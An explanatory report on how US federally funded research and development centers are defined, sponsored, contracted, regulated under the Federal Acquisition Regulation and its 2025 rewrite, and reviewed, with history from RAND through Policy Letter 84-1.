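# Sponsoring agreements, competition bans and congressional caps: how the United States controls its federally funded research centers, and whether the model suits frontier AI

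## What is a federally funded research and development center?

A federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC, is a research organization run by a private contractor and funded almost entirely by the United States government, usually for decades. Its staff work for a university, a nonprofit or, less often, a company, so they are not civil servants. But their work is part of a federal agency's own business, such as confirming that a rocket is ready to launch or developing a new kind of radar. The rules for these centers are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the general rulebook for government purchasing. *Part 35* allows an agency to set up a center only for a "special long-term research or development need" that the agency's own staff and existing contractors cannot meet as effectively.

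Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a background report for the Congressional Research Service, counted 41 centers in February 2026, with 12 agencies as sponsors or co-sponsors. In fiscal year 2024 the centers carried out over $31 billion of federally funded research and development, or 17% of all the research and development that the government financed, up from 5% in 1953. But the number of centers has fallen from a peak of 74 in 1969, according to *FFRDCs—A Primer*, a guide by MITRE, a nonprofit that operates six of the centers.

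The Department of Energy's 16 centers, which include Los Alamos and the other national laboratories, account for about two-thirds of total spending, based on Gallo's figures. The Department of Defense has ten centers and about 15% of the spending. Spending by individual centers varies by a factor of about a thousand. Sandia National Laboratories spent $4.6 billion in 2024, while the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses, which serves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, spent $4.4 million, though the same chapter of the FAR governs both.

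### Sponsors and operators

Every center has a sponsor, the agency that manages, funds and monitors it and is responsible for its overall use. Several agencies can share the role if one agrees to lead as "primary sponsor". Anyone else, inside or outside government, who pays the center for a particular piece of work is a nonsponsor. A rewrite of the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), begun in 2025, kept these definitions. The new text, *FAR Overhaul*, moved the rules for centers from section 35.017, which most of the literature still cites, to subpart 35.4. The law firm Wiley (2026) reports in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* that virtually all agencies have already adopted the rewritten parts as deviations from the old regulation. The formal rule covering part 35 was proposed in September 2026.

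The operator is the university, nonprofit or company that holds the contract to run the center. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, calls it the "parent organization". Operators and centers are easy to confuse, partly because of their names. MITRE is an operator. Its largest center is the National Security Engineering Center, which works for the Defense Department, and MITRE (2025) lists five more, for the Federal Aviation Administration, the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Health and Human Services and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Together the six spent about $2.4 billion of federal research money in 2024. The Aerospace Corporation operates a single center, which is also called Aerospace. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) operates Lincoln Laboratory, which is on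 an Air Force base outside Boston.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation requires a center to be either an autonomous organization or an identifiably separate unit of its parent. Some restrictions on the center, including the ban on competing with industry, need not apply to the parent's other businesses.

The Defense Department sponsors ten centers. The three largest, MITRE's defense center, Aerospace and Lincoln Laboratory, accounted for 85% of the ten centers' spending in 2024. The table compares these three, using 2024 spending figures from Gallo and other data from GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022), an audit of all ten.

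| | Lincoln Laboratory | Aerospace | National Security Engineering Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | MIT | The Aerospace Corporation | MITRE |
| Founded | 1951 | 1960 | 1958 |
| Type | Research and development laboratory | Systems engineering and integration center | Systems engineering and integration center |
| Primary sponsor | Defense Department's research and engineering office | Air Force acquisition office | Defense Department's research and engineering office |
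| Federally funded research and development, FY2024 | $1,361 million | $1,310 million | $1,432 million |
| Defense Department obligations, FY2021 | $727 million | $605 million | $777 million |
| Defense projects, FY2021 | 636 | 201 | 317 |
| Approximate value of the contracts GAO examined, with options | $8.3 billion over ten years | $12 billion over ten years | $11.6 billion over ten years, in two contracts |

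The two spending rows measure different things. GAO counted what the Defense Department committed in 2021, while Gallo's figures cover research funded by any federal agency in 2024.

A Defense Department center has many customers inside the government. Lincoln Laboratory works for the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the defense intelligence agencies, among others. GAO calls these customers "work sponsors". They request and fund projects, but before each project goes on contract, the primary sponsor has to approve it by determining that the work suits the center and that only this center can meet the need.

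### Three types of center

The Defense Department sorts centers by what they do, and the National Science Foundation, which keeps the government's master list, has adopted the same scheme.

Of the 41 centers, 26 are research and development laboratories, which build things at least to the prototype stage. They include nearly all the famous centers, such as Los Alamos and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Lincoln Laboratory is also one, and its specialties range from radar and lasers to integrated circuits and spacecraft.

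The ten study and analysis centers advise officials who have to make a decision, giving them independent analysis of policy, strategy and alternatives. Most are small. Project Air Force, which the RAND Corporation runs, spent $48 million in 2024, less than 4% of Lincoln Laboratory's total.

The work of systems engineering and integration centers is harder to picture. An agency that wants, say, a new satellite network will buy the parts from industry, but somebody has to help it choose the overall design, write the specifications, make sure that one company's equipment works with another's, and test the result. That is what Aerospace does for military space programs and what MITRE's defense center does for command systems, surveillance and much else. Only five centers fall in this class. MITRE operates four of them and the Aerospace Corporation operates the fifth, so arguments about this type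 of center are in practice arguments about two nonprofits. (MITRE's other two centers fall elsewhere: its aviation center counts as a laboratory and its health center as a study and analysis center.)

The case for special centers is also most disputed in systems engineering. The Professional Services Council, a trade association of government contractors, argued in 2012 that private firms could do this work at least as well as the centers, and that a 2009 law had produced a good number of firms free of conflicts of interest. It did not extend the argument to laboratories, acknowledging that their test facilities exceed those of its members. The council's members would gain from the systems engineering work, which is a reason to discount its view of their abilities somewhat. But the Defense Business Board, an advisory panel to the department, reached a partly similar view in 2016. It thought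 that for-profit companies could by then supply most of the technical services that once only a center could provide, but that there were often still sound reasons to use a center, such as avoiding conflicts of interest or needing access to companies' confidential information. On that view, centers differ from companies less in skill than in their freedom from conflicts of interest and their access to confidential information, both of which come from the rules that govern centers.

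### What each side gets

The most valuable thing a center receives is special access. The FAR describes this as access to government and supplier data, government employees and government facilities "beyond that which is common to the normal contractual relationship". MITRE's primer describes tasks that require supplier data, such as helping an agency plan a purchase, evaluating the technical side of companies' bids, advising the board that picks the winner, and later helping to judge the winner's performance. Federal policy treats such work as "closely associated" with functions that only government employees may carry out. A 2011 policy letter from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, the White House office for purchasing rules, allows agencies to give it to FFRDCs. A center doing this work reads the confidential plans of competing manufacturers, which would have good reason not to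 share anything if the center could bid against them the following year.

The operator also receives steady work without competing for it. Federal law normally requires open competition, but an agency may make a sole-source award, giving a contract to one chosen supplier without inviting rival bids, when it needs to establish or maintain an essential research or engineering capability at an FFRDC. Officials must justify the award in writing. All 11 contracts that GAO examined for the Defense Department's ten centers were sole-source.

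Competition can arise over who operates a center or over individual pieces of work. The Department of Energy holds contests to choose operators, and in 2018 it gave Los Alamos to a new partnership after safety problems under the previous operator (the University of California belonged to both teams). The Defense Department has historically not held such contests. Whichever agency sponsors it, a center is sheltered from competition over individual pieces of work because the sponsor assigns its tasks under an existing contract.

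Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government must pay the operator's allowable costs rather than a price fixed in advance, because nobody can specify or price research well enough beforehand. Anything paid on top of those costs is a fee. Under the contracts GAO examined, the Aerospace Corporation earned a fixed fee, while MIT earned none for Lincoln Laboratory.

In return, the operator accepts limits that few other contractors face. Its center must be free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning other business that could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage, and it must disclose its affairs to the sponsor. It may not compete with other firms for federal work, except for a contract to operate an FFRDC. It can work for other agencies only if the sponsor allows it and the private sector cannot do the work. It may not manufacture in quantity unless legislation permits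 it. Congress also sets a yearly ceiling on how much work the Defense Department's centers may do for the department. The sponsor writes most of these terms into a sponsoring agreement, which lasts at most five years before a review and renewal.

The sponsor has obligations too. It is supposed to keep its level of support reasonably steady, because a center that cannot look for other customers has little protection if the sponsor loses interest. It must also have enough expertise of its own to judge the center's work, because without competing bids it has no market test of what it is buying.

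### Why not use civil servants?

An agency could avoid much of this apparatus by hiring the scientists itself, but officials in the 1940s widely believed that federal personnel rules made it too hard to recruit and keep technical talent. Gallo notes that people still believe this. Contractors employ a center's staff, so many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply. Long contracts also give people a reason to stay. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an Energy Department center, has operated under the same contract since 1964.

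How much of this flexibility remains is disputed. In 2013 three think tanks with quite different politics (the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the Center for American Progress and the Heritage Foundation) jointly complained that hundreds of Energy Department staff at the laboratories' site offices were approving and double-checking decisions that managers and research teams should have made alone. But the department's laboratories have had serious failures. In 2004 mishandled classified data and a laser accident that partly blinded a student shut Los Alamos for seven months, at a cost of $370 million. Contractor status lets an agency avoid the civil service pay scale, but the agency still has to decide how closely to supervise the work.

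### Companies and universities

The FAR lets industrial firms operate centers, and a few do. Leidos Biomedical Research, part of the contractor Leidos, runs the government's cancer research laboratory at Frederick, Maryland. According to MITRE's primer, the Defense Department allows only nonprofits to operate its centers. GAO's general description of the department's operators includes private industry, but universities and nonprofit corporations run all ten centers on the actual list. The primer suggests that even where companies are eligible, most would find the restrictions burdensome and at odds with running a business. MITRE operates centers itself, so it is describing its own sacrifices, but the small number of companies that run centers is consistent with its account.

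Universities can also operate FFRDCs, as MIT does with Lincoln Laboratory, so these centers are sometimes confused with university affiliated research centers. There are 15 affiliated centers, all under Defense Department sponsors. Like FFRDCs, they have a long-term relationship with one part of the department, access to sensitive information and sole-source funding, typically more than $6 million a year. But an affiliated center must belong to a university and have education as part of its mission, and it has more freedom than an FFRDC to compete for public and private research contracts. It also has looser oversight. The military service or agency that sponsors it supervises policy and contracts but does not have to approve each project, as an FFRDC's primary sponsor does.

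An organization that finds the FFRDC terms too restrictive can change its status. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University was once an FFRDC and is now a university affiliated research center. Other organizations gave up special status altogether to compete with industry.

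## How did the rules come about?

An organization could once become a center, or stop being one, with little formality. Before 1967 the government had no agreed definition of a center, and before 1984 it had no common rules for founding, reviewing or closing one. The Office of Technology Assessment's *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995), a background paper for Congress, traces the centers to the Second World War, when virtually all of the country's scientific talent worked in universities and private industry. A wartime office under the engineer Vannevar Bush hired that talent by contract rather than trying to build up government laboratories to match.

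After the war, most of the scientists wanted to return to their universities, but the military wanted to keep some of them. The Army Air Forces, soon to become the Air Force, shared the usual doubts about civil service hiring and did not expect a university to want a highly classified project. So in March 1946 it gave Douglas, an aircraft manufacturer, a $10 million contract for long-range military studies, called Project RAND. Rival manufacturers disliked having a competitor so close to Air Force planning, while Douglas believed it was losing other contracts because the Air Force wanted to look even-handed. In 1948 RAND became an independent nonprofit, with initial funding from the Ford Foundation. This separated advice from manufacturing in this case, decades before the government made such separation a general rule.

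Changes of form like this one partly explain why sources disagree about founding dates. RAND's contract dates from 1946 and the corporation from 1948, while MITRE dates RAND to 1947. Gallo mistakenly lists Lincoln Laboratory among the wartime foundations. It dates from 1951, after MIT's wartime radar laboratory had closed and the three military services had asked MIT for a new laboratory to work on air defense.

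### The Bell Report

By the early 1960s, federal spending on research and development had grown from about $100 million a year before World War II to an expected $12.4 billion, and about 80% of it went to outside institutions. In July 1961 President Kennedy asked his budget director, David Bell, to review the whole system of contracts. The Bureau of the Budget delivered its *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually known as the Bell Report, the following April. It was also signed by the Secretary of Defense and the heads of NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission, who ran the three largest research agencies. It is therefore no surprise that they concluded the government should keep relying heavily on contractors. Their criticisms are more credible, because many applied to the agencies they ran.

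The most serious criticism concerned contractors' influence over government decisions. Bell's group held that full-time officials, answerable to the President and Congress, must decide what research to do, who does it and at what cost. But it found that agencies, particularly the Defense Department, had "come dangerously close" to letting contract employees perform the functions of top officials, though it believed that agencies were already correcting this. For the longer term, it wanted the government to have enough expertise of its own that "outside technical advice does not become de facto technical decisionmaking". An official who cannot follow a technical argument has little choice but to accept the adviser's conclusion. The group also warned that a series of contracts, each justified on its own merits, could together erode an agency's ability to manage its programs.

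Low federal pay made that expertise hard to get. Many officials who ran major programs earned substantially less than the contractors' employees who carried out parts of them. According to the Bureau of the Budget, the government had failed for at least ten years to attract or keep its share of several kinds of people, from new doctoral graduates in physics and mathematics to senior laboratory directors. The group proposed raising federal pay to match similar private jobs rather than holding contractors down to federal salaries. Where competition did not keep costs in check, the same standard would determine which contractor salaries the government would reimburse. A senior official would have to personally approve each salary above a certain level, perhaps $25,000 a year.

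The government's own laboratories had problems besides pay. Contractors often got the more interesting assignments, and their scientists could take technical arguments directly to an agency's leaders, which government scientists frequently could not do. Agencies could also turn to contractors instead of fixing problems in their own operations. Bell's group wanted laboratory directors to have more authority over staff and money, including a fund for projects of their own choosing. It also suggested a "Government institute", a public body with its own board and pay system, supervised by an agency head. Such an institute would have had much of a nonprofit contractor's flexibility while remaining part of the government.

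The group was less sure about conflicts of interest. It treated one standard as already widely accepted: a firm that advises the government on a weapon should not then seek the contract to develop or supply it. It added that nonprofits need the same rule, since their managers also have a strong interest in keeping the institution going. The group found it harder to decide whether a center should be free to find other customers, and officials and the organizations themselves disagreed about this. Its tentative answer depended on the center's work. RAND was valuable for its detachment, which too much control by one agency might damage, so it should feel free to serve many clients. The Aerospace Corporation was valuable mainly as the agent of a single client and should stay that way, at least for the time being.

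The Bureau of the Budget also defended paying fees to nonprofits, though it thought the word "fee" was misleading for organizations without shareholders. The money could help an organization get through uneven years and pay for some self-directed research, which might be needed to attract and keep good scientists. The Bureau thought that if an organization dissolved, the government should have first claim on the resources that the government had provided.

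In *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, Kennedy (1962) told Congress that he had approved the Bell report and sent it to agencies for action, and pressed for the pay reform. A Defense Science Board (1962) subcommittee on the military's in-house laboratories mostly agreed with the report's conclusions. But Bell's group had deliberately not addressed whether a corporation funded entirely by the government is public or private. It asked each agency to write its own code of conduct, and no one had yet defined a federally funded research center.

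### A definition, and a fall in numbers

The definition came in November 1967, in a memorandum from the chairman of the Federal Council for Science and Technology, a body that coordinated science policy among agencies. It renamed the "Federal Contract Research Centers", as officials had called them since about 1961, and gave them their present name. Gallo sets out its criteria. A center had to:

- perform or manage research and development, under the government's direction;
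- be separately incorporated, or a separate unit of its parent;
- receive at least 70% of its funding from the federal government, typically from one agency;
- have a long-term relationship with that agency, of about five years or more;
- work mostly in facilities that the government owned or had paid for under the contract;
- have an average annual budget of at least $500,000.

These criteria described what a center looked like, but did not forbid it to compete with industry or require anybody to check whether the government still needed it. The Office of Technology Assessment calls the definition "more descriptive than prescriptive", and notes that some organizations on the list did not fit it while some off the list did. The National Science Foundation, which had been listing research centers since the early 1950s, kept substantially the same list under the new heading. The new name was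 also slow to catch on. In the Commanders Digest (1975), a Pentagon periodical, the Defense Department's research director still wrote of Federal Contract Research Centers, and conceded that no clearly defined distinction separated them from other nonprofits. The centers tended to work mainly for the department, have no commercial affiliations and rely on annual sole-source contracts, so some of the later rules were already common practice.

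By then the number of centers was falling fast. The Office of Technology Assessment counted 74 at the peak in 1969 and roughly 40 by the mid-1970s. The Defense Department accounted for nearly all of the decline, going from 43 centers in 1972 to fewer than ten a few years later. MITRE attributes the decline to a change in the market, as companies and civil servants caught up with the centers. The congressional history partly supports this. Operations research, the mathematical study of military operations, had been an esoteric wartime specialty, but once universities routinely taught it, consulting firms could hire the graduates. The history also describes a period of political criticism, in which centers expanded into civilian work and many fell into disfavor. Universities, meanwhile, had come to see secret research as a poor fit with open inquiry.

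Few of these organizations closed. Far more often, the Defense Department removed the designation and the organization carried on without it, sometimes as a business. The falling count therefore overstates how much research capacity the government lost, but it shows how easily a sponsor could add or remove the designation when no rule governed the decision.

### Policy Letter 84-1

Congress had meanwhile asked a Commission on Government Procurement to look at the centers. *Inspection of the Policies and Procedures for the Designation and Continuation* (1993), by the Department of Energy's inspector general, reports the commission's 1972 advice. The commission wanted to keep the centers as an option for needs that nothing else could meet effectively. It said the head of the agency should approve each new center, plan for its termination, including who would own the assets, and reconsider the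 need for it perhaps every three years.

The Energy Department did not want a common policy. It regarded its laboratories as facilities that contractors happened to run, and in 1981 one of its procurement officials wrote that the department had no FFRDCs, "with perhaps the exception" of its solar energy institute. The department had also asked the National Science Foundation what a laboratory gained from being on the list, and learned that the only benefit was perceived prestige. A more balanced internal paper from 1980 credited centers with independent analysis and long institutional memory, but warned that a sponsor that depended on that memory might find it hard to end the relationship even when the work was substandard.

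The Office of Federal Procurement Policy went ahead anyway with Policy Letter 84-1, dated April 4, 1984 (49 Federal Register 14462), which applied to every agency. Most of its requirements match a problem that someone had already pointed out.

Before founding a center, a sponsor had to determine that existing sources could not meet its needs and publish at least three notices of its plans over 90 days. Industry had complained since at least 1962 that the new nonprofits were intruding on its work, and the notices let companies object before a center was founded. The sponsor also needed enough expertise to judge the center's work, which was Bell's main concern. It needed controls to keep costs reasonable too, because a contractor that recovers all its costs has little reason to cut them.

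The center's mission had to be clear enough to separate its work from work that belonged elsewhere. This requirement addressed the Pentagon's difficulty in telling its centers from other nonprofits, but how well it worked depended on how narrowly the sponsor defined the mission. GAO's *Competition* (1988) reported that the work of the 12 centers it examined generally fell within their mission statements. A center can easily stay within a broad mission, however, and the Pentagon official who oversaw one of the 12, the Institute for Defense Analyses, told GAO that the institute's mission was so broad that nearly any suitable project could be related to it.

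Other terms dealt with conflicts of interest. The bans on competing with other firms and on manufacturing in quantity turned the lesson of Project RAND and Bell's standard for advisers into general rules. The letter was much less definite about outside customers. It required the sponsor to state whether the center could accept work from anyone else, but did not specify which of Bell's two models to follow, RAND with many clients or Aerospace with one.

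The remaining terms covered closure and renewal. The Office of Technology Assessment found that agencies had typically settled case by case who owned a center's assets and what happened to them if it closed. The letter required sponsors to provide for this in advance. It also set the five-year limit on agreements and required a review before each renewal, covering the sponsor's continuing need, alternative sources, and the center's performance and cost controls. This was the commission's idea with a longer interval. It addressed the Energy Department's worry about dependence by making sponsors reconsider the arrangement regularly, although the final decision remained with the head of the agency that depended on the center.

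Existing centers had to comply by their next renewal or within five years, whichever came first. The Energy Department replied that its existing contract procedures would satisfy the policy, and its inspector general found no sign that the procurement office had disagreed.

### The competition exemption and the move into regulation

As late as 1982, White House staff could find no statute that defined an FFRDC. In the same year as the policy letter, Congress put the term into the Competition in Contracting Act, which contains the exemption that agencies use for sole-source awards to centers. The exemption covers both FFRDCs and "an educational or other nonprofit institution". By its wording, a university or other nonprofit can qualify without FFRDC status, but a company running a center cannot.

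The exemption preserved a practice that the Pentagon had described as usual in 1975. It added little for the Energy Department, because the Atomic Energy Act already let the department extend its laboratory contracts without competition. The department took two naval reactor laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, off the list in 1992, and its inspector general found no effect on their contracts, missions or work.

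The act probably made centers more attractive to other agencies, however. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, many people thought that ordinary contracting became slower and more complex after the act passed. Centers had been exempted from competition because of their rare expertise, but the exemption also made them a faster way to get work done. An official with an urgent problem could wait months for a competition to finish, or could give the task to a center that already had a contract.

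The procurement office's policy entered the Federal Acquisition Regulation in February 1990. MITRE describes the new section as essentially a codification of the 1984 letter. The wording supports this, since the tests for founding a center in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Establishing or changing an FFRDC* (2016), which carry the 1990 date, are nearly identical to those the Energy Department's inspector general copied from the letter. One addition may have been the expectation that a center provide "a quick response capability", which the Office of Technology Assessment thought was perhaps the first official recognition of that role. RAND's founders, by contrast, had chosen California partly to keep Washington's daily requests at a distance.

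The regulation also confirmed that the National Science Foundation keeps the master list of centers. The foundation adds a center after the head of the sponsoring agency approves it and notifies the foundation in writing. The foundation does not judge whether the organization meets the criteria, so the agency that wants the center also decides whether it qualifies.

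## What does a sponsoring agreement require?

A sponsoring agreement is the charter in which a center's sponsor and operator settle what the center is for, whom it may work for and what happens to its property if the relationship ends. The sponsor can write it into the contract for running the center or keep it as a separate document, but must clearly label it as a sponsoring agreement. The 2025 rewrite of the FAR left most of the rules for these agreements unchanged.

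### Creating a center

An agency must meet ten conditions before signing an agreement for a new center. The Federal Acquisition Regulation lists them in section 35.017-2, renumbered 35.404 in the regulation's rewrite.

The agency must first verify that existing sources "cannot effectively meet" its special need. Read literally, this test would rule out a center if even one company could meet the need. The regulation's general policy statement is looser, covering needs that existing sources cannot meet "as effectively", which would allow a center wherever it could do the job better than companies.

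Outsiders can dispute the agency's judgment. Under the new text, the agency must publish a notice of its plans at least 90 days before the contract action and ask for comments. It must also notify the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The regulation gives neither the commenters nor the White House office a veto and does not require the agency to answer objections. If a law orders the agency to create the center, the agency can skip the notice.

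The government must also have enough expertise to "adequately and objectively evaluate" the center's work. This fits awkwardly with the first condition, because the agency has to argue both that its own staff cannot do the work as well as the center and that somebody in government can judge it. Both can be true, since an engineer may be able to assess a radar design without being able to produce one, but the two conditions are harder to meet together in a field where nearly all the experts work outside government. The regulation does not specify how an agency should demonstrate this expertise. It refers to the government's expertise rather than the agency's, so an agency could presumably borrow evaluators from elsewhere in government.

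The remaining conditions, such as cost controls, a distinct mission and approval by the head of the agency, largely match the 1984 policy letter.

The same conditions apply when a sponsor changes a center's "basic purpose and mission", but the regulation does not define such a change. A sponsor can move a center into a new field of research without publishing a notice or asking the head of the agency if it regards the field as part of the old mission, which is easy when the mission is broadly worded.

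Under 10 U.S.C. 4126, agency heads must send Congress a report on a new center's purpose, mission and scope, then wait 60 days, before using Defense Department appropriations to operate it. The rule applies to centers that did not exist before June 2, 1986, and covers the secretaries of Defense, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and Homeland Security, as well as the head of NASA. Congress does not have to vote to approve the center, but the wait gives members time to object. The yearly defense appropriations act goes further and bars new defense centers.

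### The mandatory terms

Once an agency has met these conditions, it must agree on terms with the operator. The minimum terms, in the old *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements*, did not change from February 1990 until the rewrite.

Every agreement must state the center's purpose. The sponsor later checks individual tasks against that statement.

The agreement must also provide for an orderly end to the relationship, including who takes the assets and who pays the liabilities. The regulation leaves these terms to the parties, but a separate passage on research equipment in the old part 35, section 35.014, shows what they might choose. When a university or research nonprofit used government research money to buy an item costing $5,000 or more, the parties could agree that either the contractor or the government would own it outright. They could also give it to the contractor on condition that the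 government could transfer it to itself or to a third party within 12 months of the contract's end. Such a right lets an agency pass a laboratory's instruments to a new operator, so the old one cannot use its ownership of them to make itself hard to replace.

A third term covers retained earnings, or reserves, which an operator can build up if it takes in more than it spends. The agreement must include a way to identify this money and a plan for using and disposing of it. This term matters more for an operator that earns a fee, such as the Aerospace Corporation, than for one that does not, such as MIT. The regulation does not limit the size of the reserves.

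The fourth requirement is the competition ban. The center may still answer an agency's requests for information about its qualifications or capabilities, unless the sponsor forbids it.

The agreement must also state whether the center may accept work from anyone other than the sponsor. If it may, the agreement must set out a procedure and any limits on who the customers can be. For example, a sponsor could allow work only for other federal agencies, or for state governments as well. Since the sponsor can refuse outside work altogether, two centers under the same regulation can have very different customers.

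The last term limits the agreement to five years. It can be renewed any number of times, but the review before each renewal must confirm, among other things, that the center still meets the conditions for founding one.

The sponsor may add financial terms, such as which costs need advance agreement or which factors will affect a fee. But the mandatory terms do not cover how large a center may become, what it may pay its staff or whether it may publish its findings. Any limits on those must come from other laws, the contract or the sponsor's own policies.

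The new section clearly lets a sponsor put the mandatory terms in the agreement or in its own policies and procedures. The old section was unclear because one paragraph required the agreement to contain every term, while the next allowed the sponsor to put them in its policies and procedures instead. An agency with many centers can write a term once for all of them, but someone who reads only the agreement may then miss some of the rules that bind the center.

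### How a task reaches a center

The government orders research from a center through a contract rather than through the sponsoring agreement itself, usually as a series of separate tasks. Under the regulation, each task must fall within the center's "purpose, mission, general scope of effort, or special competency". Meeting one of the four is enough, so a laboratory with rare skill in lasers could accept a laser project that had little to do with its stated mission.

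The Defense Department governs its centers under Instruction 5000.77 and adds the stricter test that GAO described. The primary sponsor must also determine that only this center can meet the need.

A primary sponsor probably cannot examine each project closely. Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE's defense center share a primary sponsor, the Defense Department's research and engineering office, and together they had 953 defense projects in fiscal year 2021. Even if only half of those were new that year, the office would have had to approve about two every working day. It probably relies heavily on the paperwork it receives. An office that requests a project wants the center's help, and the center generally wants the work. Only the primary sponsor has a duty to refuse unsuitable projects, but it must also keep support for the center steady.

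An agency that is not a sponsor must take more steps to get work from a center. Suppose the Coast Guard, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security, wanted Lincoln Laboratory to design a radar. The laboratory's sponsor would first have to permit outside use. The Coast Guard would then have to give the sponsor documents about whether the work would compete with domestic private industry. If it relied on the Economy Act, a law that lets one agency obtain work through another, it might also have to prepare a formal written justification. If the sponsor permitted it, the Coast Guard could instead contract with the laboratory directly, but it would then be responsible for following federal competition rules.

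### Co-sponsors and outside customers

The Coast Guard could avoid being treated as an outsider by signing the sponsoring agreement as a co-sponsor. It would then have a say in the comprehensive review, which the primary sponsor must coordinate with any co-sponsors. It would not have equal control, because the primary sponsor keeps responsibility for the center's overall use.

A center can have several co-sponsors and many other customers besides its primary sponsor. The primary sponsor's main privilege is deciding who else may use the center and on what conditions.

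Other customers can also protect a center from its sponsor. A sponsor that decides to withdraw must inform the other agencies that use the center and give them a chance to take over. It has to phase the center out only if none of them does. A center with satisfied customers elsewhere in government therefore depends less on its sponsor's continued interest than one that works for a single agency. By allowing a lot of outside work, a sponsor may weaken its threat to close the center.

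### What the 2025 rewrite changed

President Trump ordered the rewrite of the regulation in April 2025, in an executive order called "Restoring Common Sense to Federal Procurement" (Wright, *Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation and its Impact to Army Acquisition*, 2026). George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) calls it the regulation's most comprehensive rewrite in over 40 years. The effect on centers was much smaller. A comparison by the law firm Schwabe, *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting*, shows 828 additions and deletions across part 35, but most of those in the rules for centers only shorten sentences or replace "shall" with "must", though a few could matter.

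| Subject | Old text (35.017) | New text (35.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before founding a center | Notices required by another section, 5.205(b) | At least one notice, 90 days or more ahead |
| Using privileged access to compete | "Not the Government's intent" | Centers "must not" do it |
| Reach of the competition ban | Responses to an agency's "request for proposal" | "Federal contracts" |
| The ban and the center's parent | Sponsor "not required" to apply it | "Does not apply" |
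| Examples of outside customers | Other agencies, state and local governments, nonprofits, companies | The same, without companies |
| Who ensures that a nonsponsor's task fits the center | The sponsor | Nobody named |
| Assets when the relationship ends | Ownership "readily and equitably determined" | Agreement must "clearly define" ownership |

On paper, the rules on competition became firmer. A statement of intent became a prohibition, and it now covers federal contracts in general, including those that an agency awards without a request for proposal. However, the new wording is slightly more favorable to the parent organization. The old wording did not require a sponsor to extend the ban to the parent, which implied that the sponsor could. The new wording places the parent's other business outside the standard ban. A sponsor could probably still negotiate a restriction, because the new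 section also allows "other provisions as needed", but it would have less support in the text.

The notice requirement is weaker than it was under the 1984 policy, which called for at least three notices over 90 days. Companies still have about three months to comment, but the rule now requires only one notice, so a company that misses it may not see another.

It is unclear whether the rewrite was meant to exclude private companies as customers. *FAR Overhaul* removes them from the list of possible nonsponsors, and its policy statement mentions only work for other "agencies", where the old one covered anyone "other than the sponsoring agency". But the list consists of examples, and the definition of a nonsponsor still includes organizations outside the federal government. A sponsor could still defend allowing work for companies under the new text, though less easily than before.

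The most puzzling change is that the sponsor no longer has an explicit duty to ensure that work for other agencies fits the center. All work must still fit, and the sponsor is still defined as responsible for the center's overall use, so the duty arguably survives. But if a center accepted unsuitable work from another agency, the sponsor could now more easily blame the agency that ordered it.

The version that applies depends on the agency. Most sponsors now work from subpart 35.4, because nearly every agency has adopted the new text as a deviation, a temporary departure from the regulation. But section 35.017 remains the codified regulation until a final rule takes effect, and an agency without a deviation must follow it. According to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, comments on the proposed rule were due by October 19, 2026, and the proposal gave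 no date for a final rule.

A sponsor that signed a five-year agreement shortly before adopting the new text may have written the old wording into it, including the duty to check other agencies' tasks. Unless the parties amend the agreement, that wording could stay in force until 2030.

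## Does the five-year review ever change anything?

The comprehensive review is a sponsor's regular chance to close a center, shrink it or look for a replacement. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Reviewing FFRDC's*, section 35.017-4 of the old text, the review should cover five things:

- whether the sponsor still has the special technical needs that the center meets, and at what level;
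- whether other sources could meet them;
- how efficiently and effectively the center meets them, including whether it has stayed objective, independent, quick to respond, up to date in its field and familiar with the sponsor's needs;
- whether the center's managers keep it cost-effective;
- whether the center still satisfies the conditions for founding one, and whether its sponsoring agreement follows the rules.

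The head of the sponsoring agency then decides whether to continue. The regulation sets no minimum standard for any of the five items and does not require anyone outside the government to take part, so agencies differ in how thoroughly they review their centers. *Federal Research* (2008), a GAO comparison of four agencies, found that Defense Department offices started their analyses one to two years before a renewal, while the Department of Health and Human Services had no formal procedure and relied on a discussion among senior managers.

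The old text also left some room to skip an item because it used the word "should." The rewritten rule, section 35.407, drops that word and ties the agency head's decision directly to the five items. The Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation* has required defense contracting officers to use the new text since February 1, 2026. ("Department of War" is the Defense Department's secondary name.)

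### How the Defense Department looks for alternatives

GAO's 2022 audit of the department's ten centers gives the fullest account of these reviews. Over about a year, the auditors read sponsoring agreements, comprehensive reviews and annual assessments, and interviewed the officials responsible. They also read the justifications for ten of the eleven sole-source contracts; the eleventh was classified.

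Every sponsor had looked for alternatives and stayed with the center it had, but the searches varied a lot. The sponsor of the Software Engineering Institute, a laboratory that Carnegie Mellon University runs, asked 91 of the institute's government customers what other suppliers they had considered. Some had searched the internet or contacted other centers, and the respondents concluded that there was no feasible alternative. But all of them had already chosen the institute, so the survey excluded officials who had taken similar work elsewhere.

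The Navy searched more seriously for alternatives to the Center for Naval Analyses, its main study center. It hired an outside firm, which identified 1,645 possible alternatives and cut them to 21 by checking their track records and staff expertise. The Navy accepted that all 21 could do the work in their own areas, but it kept the center because no other single organization had every skill it wanted.

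This test strongly favors whoever already has the work. The Navy's requirements presumably reflect what it now asks the center to do, so a rival would have to match the center's particular mix of skills. The Navy could instead have divided the work among several of the 21, although each contractor would then need access to sensitive information and somebody would have to combine the results. GAO does not mention any estimate of what dividing the work would cost or save. According to six of the ten justifications, other sources could meet some of the requirements but not all.

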